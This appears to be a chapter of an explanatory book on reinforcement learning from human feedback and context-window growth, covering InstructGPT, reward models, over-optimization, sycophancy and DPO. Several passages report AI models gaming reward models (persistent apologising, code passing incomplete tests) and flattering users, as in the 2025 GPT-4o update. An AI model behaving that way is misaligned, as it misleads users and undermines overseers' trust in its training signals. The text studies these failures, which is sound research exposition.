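Stiennon and colleagues therefore supervised their labelers much more closely. They trained the labelers on examples, answered questions in a shared chat room and dismissed the worst performers. Before comparing two summaries, labelers wrote down their interpretation of each one without having seen the original post, which exposed ambiguities that a reader of the post might miss. In a check on one set of summaries, labelers agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73 percent of the time.

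### Demonstrations and comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually begins with demonstrations. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who wrote good replies to about 13,000 prompts (the text a user gives the model). The contractors also wrote most of the prompts, and OpenAI's customers wrote the rest. Ouyang and colleagues then trained GPT-3 on the replies. This step, called supervised fine-tuning, uses the same next-token loss as pretraining, but on different text.

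Next, for each of about 33,000 prompts, a labeler ranked between four and nine of the models' replies from best to worst. Ranking four replies produces six pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine produces 36. Rankings are more consistent than marks out of ten, because two people can agree that one reply is better than another without agreeing on how good either is.

The comparisons train a reward model, which takes a prompt $x$ and a complete reply $y$ and produces a single number, $r(x, y)$. It is a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it gives one score instead of a probability for every token. For a pair in which the labeler preferred reply $y_w$ to reply $y_l$, the loss is:

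$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}$$

The function $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, which turns the gap between the two rewards into a predicted probability that a person would prefer $y_w$.

| Reward of preferred reply minus reward of the other | Predicted chance of being preferred | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
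| 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 |

The loss depends only on the difference between two replies' rewards, so adding 10 to every reward would not change the loss. After training the reward model, Ouyang and colleagues therefore shifted the rewards so that the contractors' own replies averaged zero.

How often labelers agree with each other roughly limits how accurately a reward model can predict their choices. InstructGPT's labelers agreed 73 percent of the time. To test whether reward models generalized to new labelers, Ouyang and colleagues split the labelers into five groups and trained reward models on data from four groups at a time. The models predicted 72 percent of the choices of labelers they had trained on and 70 percent of the choices of the group left out.

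Stiennon and colleagues also tested whether their reward models responded to meaning. They swapped the roles of the people in summaries, similar to changing "dog bites man" to "man bites dog". Their larger reward model scored the original higher about 97 percent of the time. Reward models also have systematic flaws, including a bias toward long replies, and these became a major concern after 2022.

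### One score for a whole reply

In the reinforcement learning stage, the language model receives a prompt and writes a reply, choosing each token according to its own probabilities. The reward model scores the finished reply, and an update to the parameters makes high-scoring replies more probable. The full reward is:

$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi^{\text{RL}}(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

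$\pi^{\text{RL}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model being trained assigns to the whole reply, which by the chain rule is the product of its token probabilities. $\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the starting model, after supervised fine-tuning, assigns to the same reply. The second term penalizes drift from the starting model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm over replies from the model being trained is called the KL divergence.

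For Stiennon and colleagues' final 6.7-billion-parameter summarizer, the KL divergence was 14 and $\beta$ was 0.05, so the average penalty was 0.7. A divergence of 14 means the model's summaries were typically about a million times as probable as under the starting model. In a 40-token summary, this amounts to making each token only about 1.4 times as probable.

The penalty preserves some variety in the replies. It also keeps them similar to the ones the reward model was trained on, which matters because the model's scores are unreliable for unfamiliar text. Ouyang and colleagues found that people rated InstructGPT's replies poorly when $\beta$ was 0 or 2, and that values of 0.01 to 0.02 worked best.

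To see how a single score can train a model that produces one token at a time, compare the two kinds of update. Pretraining adjusts the parameters to increase a sum over the tokens of a human-written text, in which every token has a weight of 1. The simplest kind of reinforcement learning uses almost the same sum, but over a reply $y_1, \ldots, y_T$ that the model wrote itself:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} A \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}), \qquad A = R(x, y) - b$$

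The weight $A$ is the reward for the whole reply minus $b$, the average reward for the model's replies to this prompt. The update makes every token in the reply more probable if $A$ is positive and less probable if $A$ is negative.

Suppose a user gives the model a page of the lighthouse novel where Marguerite lights the lamp because fog has come in, and asks why she lit it. The model writes two replies, and the expected reward is 0.5.

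| Reply | Reward | Weight on every token |
|---|---|---|
| She lit it because of the fog. | 1.5 | +1 |
| She lit it because a ship called. | −0.5 | −1 |

Both replies contain the words "She lit it because" after exactly the same context, so the two updates cancel for those words. Where the replies diverge, "of the fog" becomes more probable and "a ship called" less probable. Comparing whole replies was enough to direct the update to the point where they differed, without the reward model having to mark the invented words.

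Reinforcement learning penalizes the model's own bad replies, while a next-token loss on the correct reply would not single out the invented ship. Because the model trains on text it wrote itself, reinforcement learning also addresses Stiennon and colleagues' complaint that models learn only to continue human text.

With real replies, this method is noisy. Two replies rarely share their first half, and a good reply may contain a bad sentence that the update reinforces along with the rest. Averaging over many replies reduces the noise, and InstructGPT trained on 256,000. Both groups also used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that limits how much each update can change the probabilities. A separate network re-estimates the expected reward after every token, so the weights can vary within a reply. If the estimate drops at "a ship", the update lowers the probability of those words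 most. But the estimates still predict the score for the whole reply, and the reward model never scores a token on its own.

InstructGPT's training also kept the old objective as an extra term. Ouyang and colleagues mixed pretraining text into the reinforcement learning stage and maximized:

$$E\big[R(x, y)\big] + \gamma\, E\big[\log \pi^{\text{RL}}(z)\big]$$

The first average is over prompts and the model's replies to them. The second is the next-token objective again, averaged over passages $z$ from GPT-3's pretraining data and weighted by $\gamma = 27.8$. Without this second term, the models lost some of the abilities they had learned in pretraining.

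### Summaries that people preferred

Stiennon and colleagues trained their summarizers on Reddit posts, to which posters often add a one- or two-sentence summary. They kept only posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, so that labelers could not prefer a summary simply because it was longer and included more. Labelers compared each model's summaries with the ones the posters had written.

People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to human-written summaries 61 percent of the time. They preferred the summaries of a supervised model ten times as large, which had learned only from the human-written summaries, 43 percent of the time. A model trained purely to imitate human summaries would be unlikely to produce ones that people prefer to the originals.

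Even within the narrow range of lengths, the feedback models wrote longer summaries, and labelers tended to prefer them. To correct for length, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicted the labelers' choices from the source of each summary and the ratio of the lengths, then calculated what the preferences would have been for summaries of equal length. For the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model, this lowered the rate at which labelers preferred its summaries to human ones by about 5 percentage points, to roughly 65 percent. Length accounted for about a third of the model's advantage over a supervised model of the same size.

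Labelers also rated the summaries from 1 to 7 on coherence, accuracy, coverage of the important points and overall quality. The feedback models did better on all four and improved most on coverage. The 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model got a perfect overall score for 45 percent of its summaries, compared with 20 percent for the supervised model and 23 percent for the summaries written by Reddit users. Coverage is the most relevant rating here because it falls when a summary omits something important from the text in the window, but longer summaries have room to cover more, so some of this improvement may come from length.

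The improvement carried over to news articles, which the feedback models had not trained on. The 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model scored 5.25 out of 7 for overall quality. A model of the same size trained on news summaries scored 5.4, but its summaries were about 70 percent longer.

### InstructGPT and invented content

Ouyang and colleagues extended the method from a single task to the range of tasks OpenAI's customers requested, such as brainstorming and rewriting emails. Labelers preferred the replies of the largest InstructGPT model, with 175 billion parameters, to those of GPT-3 about 85 percent of the time. They even preferred the replies of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the full GPT-3.

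Labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 85 percent of the time, partly because GPT-3 had little indication of what it was supposed to do. When Ouyang and colleagues put examples of instructions and good replies in GPT-3's context window, the rate fell to 71 percent. Labelers who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as those who had, and the results were similar on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3.

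People can prefer one reply over another for many reasons, such as its tone, format or length, or simply because it is an answer and not another question. Ouyang and colleagues also measured how often models made up information on closed-domain tasks, such as summarizing an article, in which the reply should contain only information from the supplied text. This measurement bears more directly on ignored context than preferences do. GPT-3 made up information 41 percent of the time on these tasks, and InstructGPT 21 percent.

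In a closed-domain task, the context window contains all the information the model needs, so a short window or a gap in the model's knowledge cannot explain made-up statements. A labeler can also check every statement against the text. Only about 12 percent of the roughly 3,200 test prompts were closed-domain, though, so the figures come from a few hundred prompts.

A model can also fail to use a text by overlooking what it says. A low rate of invention does not rule this out, because a reply that repeats only the first sentence of an article invents nothing. Ouyang and colleagues ran two reading tests that come closer to measuring this failure. In SQuAD, the model answers questions about a paragraph or recognizes that the paragraph does not contain the answer. In DROP, it often has to count or compare figures from the text. The scores below are for models with 175 billion parameters and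 measure, from 0 to 100, how closely an answer's words match those of the correct answer.

| Test | GPT-3 | Demonstrations only | RLHF without pretraining text | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuAD, with solved examples in the prompt | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP, with solved examples in the prompt | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |

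InstructGPT was better than GPT-3 at keeping to the information in a text, but no better at finding information in a paragraph, and without examples it did worse. The scoring may exaggerate the decline, because it compares answers with a short expected phrase, so a correct answer written as a full sentence scores lower. That would explain why InstructGPT caught up on SQuAD once examples showed it the expected form. But the version trained without pretraining text mixed into reinforcement learning stayed far behind even with examples. Reinforcement learning therefore apparently did weaken performance, and adding next-token prediction on pretraining text mostly restored it. Ouyang and colleagues call such losses an "alignment tax".

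### How much came from demonstrations

Unlike GPT-3, InstructGPT was trained on demonstrations and then with reinforcement learning, and both steps made people more likely to prefer its replies. Ouyang and colleagues also tested a model that trained on the demonstrations but skipped the reinforcement learning. People preferred this model to GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had examples in its prompt, but they preferred InstructGPT to this model 73 percent of the time.

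Their effects on accuracy differed greatly. OpenAI published the following results, which combine models of several sizes. TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Models have to answer them from general knowledge.

| Measure | GPT-3 | Demonstrations only | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented content in closed-domain tasks | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
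| Score on TruthfulQA | 22.4% | 20.6% | 41.3% |
| Replies suitable for a customer assistant | 81.1% | 88.0% | 90.2% |

On TruthfulQA, demonstrations did not help and reinforcement learning roughly doubled the score. For closed-domain tasks, demonstrations alone cut the rate of invention by about four fifths, and the model that also had reinforcement learning invented more than twice as often as the one that did not. (Ouyang and colleagues' paper gives InstructGPT's rate as 21 percent instead of 17.2, which makes the difference larger.)

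This comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. The demonstrations-only model had made sixteen passes through the demonstrations, while InstructGPT's reinforcement learning started from another version that had made two passes with some pretraining text mixed in. The demonstrations-only model may also have written shorter replies, which offer fewer chances to invent something, since the contractors' replies to their own prompts averaged only 38 tokens.

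Another possible explanation is the instructions given to labelers. Ouyang and colleagues told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness when producing the training data, and reversed this order only for the final evaluation. A reward model trained on the resulting comparisons could well score a full, useful-looking reply with an invented detail above a sparse but faithful one.

The result complicates Stiennon and colleagues' complaint about the next-token loss. Training on demonstrations uses that same loss, with the same weight on every token, yet it produced the lowest rate of invention. The training text apparently mattered more for this problem than the equal weights did. The demonstrations contained many examples of a document followed by a request and a reply that keeps strictly to the document, while web pages contain few.

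The kind of demonstration also mattered. Ouyang and colleagues trained two more copies of GPT-3, one on about a million examples from FLAN and the other on about a million from T0. Both are collections of academic language tasks rewritten as instructions. People slightly preferred the outputs of the model trained on 13,000 demonstrations. Classification and question answering dominate such collections but made up only about 18 percent of requests from OpenAI's customers.

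Stiennon and colleagues' experiment cannot separate the value of human comparisons from the value of more human work. Their labelers spent thousands of hours comparing summaries. In a fair test, the labelers would have spent the same time writing excellent summaries to train a supervised model, but this was too expensive. The supervised models had only Reddit users' summaries to learn from, so part of the feedback models' advantage may come from better data.

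The researchers tested whether reinforcement learning itself was essential. They had the supervised model, without further training, write many summaries of a post and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. When this method and PPO reached the same average reward, people judged their summaries to be about equally good. The supervised model could therefore already write summaries of that quality some of the time. The reward model could identify them, and reinforcement learning made them the usual output, which takes much less computation than writing hundreds of summaries for every post.

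OpenAI described training on human feedback as a process that "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had but that users found hard to bring out with prompts. Fine-tuning the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2 percent of the computation used for pretraining, which left little room to teach it new abilities.

### The same architecture and window

All the InstructGPT models used GPT-3's architecture, including its attention layers and its window of about 2,000 tokens. Ouyang and colleagues removed prompts of more than 1,000 tokens and limited replies to 1,000, so that both would fit. Stiennon and colleagues, whose summarizers also had a window of 2,048 tokens, excluded posts longer than 512 tokens. Human feedback changed the parameters that produce the queries, keys and values, so it could change which tokens in the window received weight, but it could not enlarge the window.

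The texts in these experiments were also far shorter than the models' context windows. InstructGPT's test prompts averaged 115 tokens, and half of them had fewer than 50. The lower rate of invented information is therefore evidence only about short passages.

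## What human feedback left unsolved, 2022 to 2026

The reward model in RLHF is a rough substitute for human judgement. *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) puts reward models at 60 to 75 percent accuracy in predicting which of two replies a person preferred. The shortfall comes partly from disagreement among labelers and partly from the reward model's own errors. Reinforcement learning tends to magnify the reward model's errors, because it makes high-scoring replies more common whether or not the score is accurate.

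*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to replies containing apologies. The language model in training began to apologise persistently, its scores rose, and the training run collapsed. Researchers call this reward over-optimization, a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

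### How the true reward rises and falls

Measuring over-optimization directly would require people to judge replies throughout training, which is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. They treated its scores as the truth and called it the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and they used most of these labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

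They optimized either with PPO or with best-of-$n$ sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of $n$ replies and which Stiennon and colleagues had also tried. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these curves fit the gold score $R$:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constant $\alpha$ describes the early gains and $\beta$ the losses that grow with further optimization. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty. With made-up values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the gold score under best-of-$n$ peaks at 1.25 when $d = 2.5$ and returns to zero at $d = 5$. The proxy's score keeps rising throughout, so a developer watching only that score would see steady progress. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly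 predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

Larger proxies and more comparisons both raised gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. The KL penalty had only the same effect as stopping early, because the gold score depended only on how far the language model had moved from its starting point. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

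Random errors in the proxy cannot easily explain the fall in the gold score. If the proxy's score were the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed and equally variable, selecting replies by the proxy's score would raise the gold score half as much as the proxy's and never lower it. A decline suggests systematic errors, such as overrating replies that apologize.

### Over-optimization in newer experiments

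Recent models show the same rise and fall. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) studied creative writing, where no program can check the result. One model wrote pairs of stories and another judged which was better. They measured the writer's progress in Elo, the chess rating system, using a separate 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes. With one trained 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before each verdict, the writer's rating peaked at 803 and then fell to 501. By that point, a writer paired with an off-the-shelf judge of the same size had reached 542, so the benefit of training the judge had disappeared.

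Judges that reasoned first were more accurate on a fixed set of human-written stories than judges that answered immediately. But writers trained with the latter reached higher peak ratings in seven of eight matched comparisons. Accuracy on a fixed test is therefore a poor guide to how well a reward model works in training. The two kinds of judge also had different training, so the experiment does not show that reasoning itself was harmful. A model gave the ratings, and a small follow-up with a different evaluator was inconclusive.

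More human comparisons help, but with sharply diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a formula for the best achievable improvement:

$$\text{improvement} \propto \sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}}$$

Here $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once $K$ exceeds roughly $\log M$, further optimization brings no benefit and risks over-optimization. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range that Aouad and colleagues tested, should raise the improvement by about 40 percent. Another 40 percent would require about 60 billion comparisons. Their data fit $\log M$ almost as well as its square root, and growth with $\log M$ would give larger returns from added comparisons. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people, and selected or reweighted existing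 replies instead of training a language model.

Developers can also collect new comparisons as the language model changes and retrain the reward model on them. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), this slows over-optimization, but each round helps less than the one before.

### Reward models that neglect the prompt

A reward model is supposed to judge whether a reply suits its prompt, meaning the user's request and any earlier conversation. Dou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in the Context*, found that a reward model can do much of this job without most of the prompt. They trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on 161,000 human comparisons of chatbot replies, then deleted more and more of the prompt, starting from the beginning.

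| Context deleted | Accuracy in predicting the preferred reply |
|---|---|
| None | 72.0% |
| 50% | 71.9% |
| 90% | 68.5% |
| 97% | 61.8% |

A reward model can learn to score replies without using the prompt, because its training loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two replies to the same prompt. If people usually prefer the clearer or politer reply, the model can lower its loss and beat the 50 percent accuracy of guessing by recognising clear and polite writing. If the prompt includes a page of a novel and a question about it, such a model would give "She lit it because a ship called" about the same score as "She lit it because of the fog", since only the page shows which is true.

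The deletion test may exaggerate the problem. Dou and colleagues found that the information needed to judge a reply usually came near the end of the context, which they deleted last. In a more direct test, they edited prompts so that a previously good reply no longer fit, and the reply's score stayed high. In one example, it rose from 2.87 to 2.95. These individual cases do not show how often this happens.

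Dou and colleagues also measured attention weights. Depending on the layer, 60 to 89 percent of the weight went to the special tokens that mark the beginning and end of the context and the reply, 5 to 22 percent to the context, and 6 to 20 percent to the reply. The weights alone therefore do not show that the reward model relied more on the reply than on the context.

One proposed remedy, AttnRM, uses another language model to identify the parts of the context that matter for judging the reply. Two extra terms in the reward model's loss then encourage attention to those parts and discourage concentrating it on just a few tokens. In summarization, a language model trained with AttnRM won 62 percent of comparisons against one trained with an ordinary reward model and lost 29 percent. For helpfulness in conversation, it won 38 percent and lost 22 percent, with the rest tied. The reward model's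 average accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of comparisons improved only from 58.8 to 60.7 percent. All the experiments used the same 8-billion-parameter base model, so larger ones may behave differently.

### Conversations with many turns

In standard RLHF, as Lambert and Calandra note, the model takes no further action on a prompt after its reply is scored. The prompt may include earlier turns of a conversation, but the score doesn't reflect later ones. A confident guess can therefore score higher than a clarifying question, even if the guess causes trouble three turns later.

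Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested how models perform when users explain a task gradually. One task is to work out how long Jay needs to have 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the single-turn version, the model gets the whole problem at once, while in the multi-turn version, a simulated user first asks how long Jay will need and then gives one fact per message.

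Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance was on average 39 percent lower when the information was split across several messages. When Laban and colleagues put all the pieces into one message, the models kept 95 percent of their original performance, so rewording the information did not cause the drop. Short context windows do not explain it either, since only one of the six tasks involved long texts.

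The models mostly became less consistent. Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times. A model's score in its best runs fell by 16 percent, while the gap between its best and worst runs more than doubled. Models often answered before they had all the facts, guessed the missing ones and then relied on their own wrong answers. Repeating all the facts in a final message raised GPT-4o's score on four of the tasks from 59.1 to 76.6, still well below the 93.0 it reached with the full instruction from the start.

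Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested whether a model's earlier replies caused its failures. They replaced those replies with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model rewrite its final answer. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, this turned 51 percent of failures into successes but also 15 percent of successes into failures. Rewriting the answer could have changed some results by itself, but a check on 40 conversations with one smaller model found a large benefit even after accounting for this. Deleting earlier replies generally helped when the task was to call other programs and hurt when it was to write code, where an earlier draft can be useful.

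Newer models do better, but the problem remains. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward and found a drop of 33 percent, compared with 39 before. Li and colleagues measured the loss as a difference in score on a scale from 0 to 1, so their results are not comparable with these percentages. They found a loss of 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 0.164 for Grok 4.5, compared with 0.193 for the older GPT-4o.

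Results from other kinds of conversation vary. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on follow-up questions, though the later questions may be harder. In *MIRAGE* (2026), a test of personal assistants that draw on a user's past information, GPT-5's performance remained nearly stable as the state of the conversation changed.

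None of these tests shows that RLHF causes the problem, because none compares models that differ only in whether they were trained with RLHF. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attribute the problem to a mismatch between what users mean and how models interpret it, rather than to a lack of ability. Training could still explain this mismatch, since rewarding a model for immediate answers does little to teach it to find out what the user means. Li and colleagues also cite work in which further reinforcement learning reduced the losses.

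### Agreement and length

A small bias among labelers can become a strong habit in the trained model. With the KL penalty, the ideal result of reinforcement learning has an exact formula, which Yang gives in the Stanford lecture:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x, y)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi^{\text{SFT}}$ is the starting model, $\beta$ is again the strength of the penalty, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a user has misread the lighthouse novel, and the starting model is equally likely to agree or to correct the mistake. If labelers prefer the agreeable reply 52.5 percent of the time, an accurate reward model scores it 0.1 higher. With $\beta = 0.05$, the odds of agreeing are multiplied by $e^{2}$, or about 7.4, and the ideal model agrees 88 percent of the time. With $\beta = 0.02$, which worked well for InstructGPT, it agrees 99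 percent of the time. Actual training usually stops short of this ideal, but it moves in the same direction.

Researchers call excessive agreement sycophancy. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) cites experiments in which people preferred sycophantic replies to correct ones at significant rates. Some kinds of sycophancy also increase after RLHF. However, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) calls the earlier evidence "mostly observational", because that evidence rarely separates the effect of the reward model from the effect of the optimization.

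The best-known case began on April 25, 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

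The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* reports that OpenAI's usual evaluations and small user trials did not reveal the update's sycophancy. Some expert testers had concerns about the model's style, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because the other results were good. The user trials, like the thumbs-up ratings, relied on people's immediate reactions, so they were unlikely to show that the answers people liked were sycophantic.

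Length bias arises in a similar way, because reward models learn people's preference for longer replies, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) notes. Evaluators now often correct for length, as Stiennon and colleagues did with summaries. Long replies can also make conversations worse. Laban and colleagues found that longer replies contain more assumptions, which a model may later treat as something the user said.

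### Faults in the data and in the method

Many of these faults are not inherent in RLHF. Dou and colleagues' reward model learned from comparisons in which early context seldom mattered. InstructGPT's labelers put helpfulness above truthfulness because their instructions told them to. In the GPT-4o case, one reward signal weakened another that had been restraining sycophancy. Developers could also use the same algorithms to reward whole conversations instead of single replies.

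Better data would not remove over-optimization, however. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the labels contained no human error, because the response that the gold model scored higher always won, but the gold score still fell. A limited number of comparisons and an imperfect reward model were enough to cause over-optimization.

Sycophancy is harder to classify. *Via Negativa* argues that no amount of preference data can eliminate it, because a choice between two replies does not record whether the labeler found the chosen reply more accurate or just more agreeable. This argument is convincing if labelers keep making the same kind of choice, but less so if they have the time and knowledge to check the facts, because they can reject agreeable errors.

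### Alternatives to the original recipe

Developers have changed where the training signal comes from, but people's judgement still enters somewhere.

| Method | What supplies the training signal | Where human judgement remains |
|---|---|---|
| Direct preference optimization | The comparisons themselves, with no separate reward model | In the comparisons, if people made them |
| AI feedback | A language model that judges replies | In the judge's training and instructions |
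| Written principles | Explicit rules that a judge applies | In the choice and wording of the rules |
| Program-checked rewards | A test of whether the answer is right | In the choice of problems and tests |

Direct preference optimization (DPO) follows from the formula for the ideal model. Rearranging it expresses the reward in terms of the language model's own probabilities:

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

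Substituting this into the reward model's loss cancels $Z(x)$, because both replies have the same prompt. The result is a loss for training the language model $\pi$ directly:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

DPO raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, using the starting model as the baseline. It takes less compute than PPO and is more stable, and Yang notes that almost all open models came to use it. But DPO learns from the same kind of comparisons, so it picks up the same biases. It can also over-optimize. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods. Correcting for length did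 not fix the problem and may have made it worse. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that a 6.9-billion-parameter model over-optimized less than a 1-billion-parameter one with these methods.

AI feedback mainly solves the problem of cost. A model can compare far more replies than people can, and it can read long conversations without fatigue. A model could also direct a reward model to the relevant part of a prompt, as the helper model in AttnRM does. But Raychev and colleagues used AI models as judges, and the writing models those judges trained still got worse after a certain point. A judge trained on people's preferences can also learn to favour replies that are long or that agree with the user.

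Written principles address those biases more directly, because developers can instruct the judge to mark down flattery. In 2022, Anthropic's Constitutional AI combined such rules with AI feedback to make replies less harmful, while people still compared replies for helpfulness. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* to use training and instructions that explicitly steer the model away from sycophancy. It also promised more safeguards based on the honesty principles in its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. *Via Negativa* favours rules about what a reply must not do over judgements of which reply is better. With either kind of rule, a model still has to interpret it, and the language model being trained can exploit mistakes in that interpretation.

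A program can check some answers without a model of human preferences. For example, it can run code against a set of tests, or compare the answer to the snowball problem with the correct one, 5 hours. Flattery and extra length don't improve the result of these checks. But the tests may be incomplete, so code can pass them without doing what the user wanted.

Checking final answers does not by itself teach a model to handle a conversation. DeepSeek trained its R1 model with program-checked rewards on mathematics and code, but in Laban and colleagues' multi-turn test R1 kept only 61 percent of its single-turn performance, about the same as the average model. Developers could apply such rewards at the end of a multi-turn task, which would penalise premature guesses that led to a wrong answer. For a summary of the lighthouse novel, a program could check the length and the spelling of "Marguerite",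 but judging whether the summary omits something important still requires a person or a model that imitates human judgement.

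## How windows grew to millions of tokens, 2021 to 2026

While some developers refined human feedback, others enlarged the context window from GPT-3's 2,048 tokens to a million or more in several models by the end of 2026. To do so, they had to make position encodings work on longer texts, reduce the computation needed for attention, and store less data about each earlier token.

### Penalties and rotations

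Press, Smith and Lewis (2021) found in *Train Short, Test Long* that the original Transformer's sine and cosine waves hardly worked beyond the training length. A model trained on 512 tokens made slightly better predictions with up to 20 extra tokens, but its predictions got worse beyond about 50 extra tokens.

Their alternative, ALiBi (attention with linear biases), has no position encoding. It subtracts a penalty from each attention score in proportion to the distance between the two tokens:

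$$\text{score}_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}} - m\,(i - j)$$

The slope $m$ is fixed and differs between heads. With eight heads, the slopes are 1/2, 1/4 and so on down to 1/256. A token ten places back gets a penalty of 5 in the first head, which multiplies its exponential by 0.007, but a penalty of only 0.04 in the last head. The first head therefore attends mostly to the nearest tokens, while the last can attend to much more distant ones.

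A 1.3-billion-parameter model with ALiBi, trained on sequences of 1,024 tokens, matched a standard model trained on sequences of 2,048 when both processed 2,048 tokens. It trained 11 percent faster and used 11 percent less memory. In smaller experiments, predictions were best at about twice the training length and remained good at 10,000 tokens.

But the penalty makes distant words hard to retrieve. Over the nearly 16,000 tokens between the two appearances of "Marguerite" in the lighthouse novel, even the gentlest slope would subtract about 62 from the name's score, which multiplies its exponential by about $10^{-27}$. A model with ALiBi can process a long text without breaking down but make almost no direct use of its beginning.

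Rotary encoding, which also dates from 2021, became more common in large models, including Meta's LLaMA and DeepSeek's models. *Higher-Dimensional Rotary Position Embedding* (2026) describes it as a rotation in several two-dimensional subspaces. The model takes the components of each query and key in pairs and treats each pair as an arrow on a flat surface. It then turns the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. The dot product of two arrows depends on their lengths and the angle between them, so the score depends on the distance between the tokens:

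$$\text{score}(m, n) = \sum_j |q_j|\,|k_j| \cos\big(\phi_j + (m - n)\,\theta_j\big), \qquad \theta_j = 10000^{-2j/d}$$

Here $m$ and $n$ are the positions of the query and the key, $q_j$ and $k_j$ are their $j$-th pairs of components, and $\phi_j$ is the angle between those pairs before any rotation. A head has $d$ components, and pair $j$ turns by an angle $\theta_j$ per token. The fastest pair turns one radian, or 57 degrees, per token, so its rotation differs by three radians between positions 10 and 7, and also between positions 1,010 and 1,007. With 128 components, the fastest pair completes a turn about every 6 tokens and the slowest about every 54,000.

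### Beyond the training length

A model that uses rotary scores can fail on text longer than it was trained on, even though the scores depend only on the distance between tokens. In *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation*, Chen, Wong and colleagues (2023) tested LLaMA, which Meta had trained on windows of 2,048 tokens. At 4,096 tokens, its perplexity on a collection of books rose from 7.20 to more than 1,000, about as bad as an untrained model's.

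Long distances produce angles that never occurred in training. Within 2,048 tokens, the slowest pair turns by only about 14 degrees. Training controls the sum of waves only over those distances. When Chen and colleagues fitted such a sum to random points between −1 and 1, it stayed within roughly that range up to a distance of 2,048 but reached values above 8,000 at longer distances.

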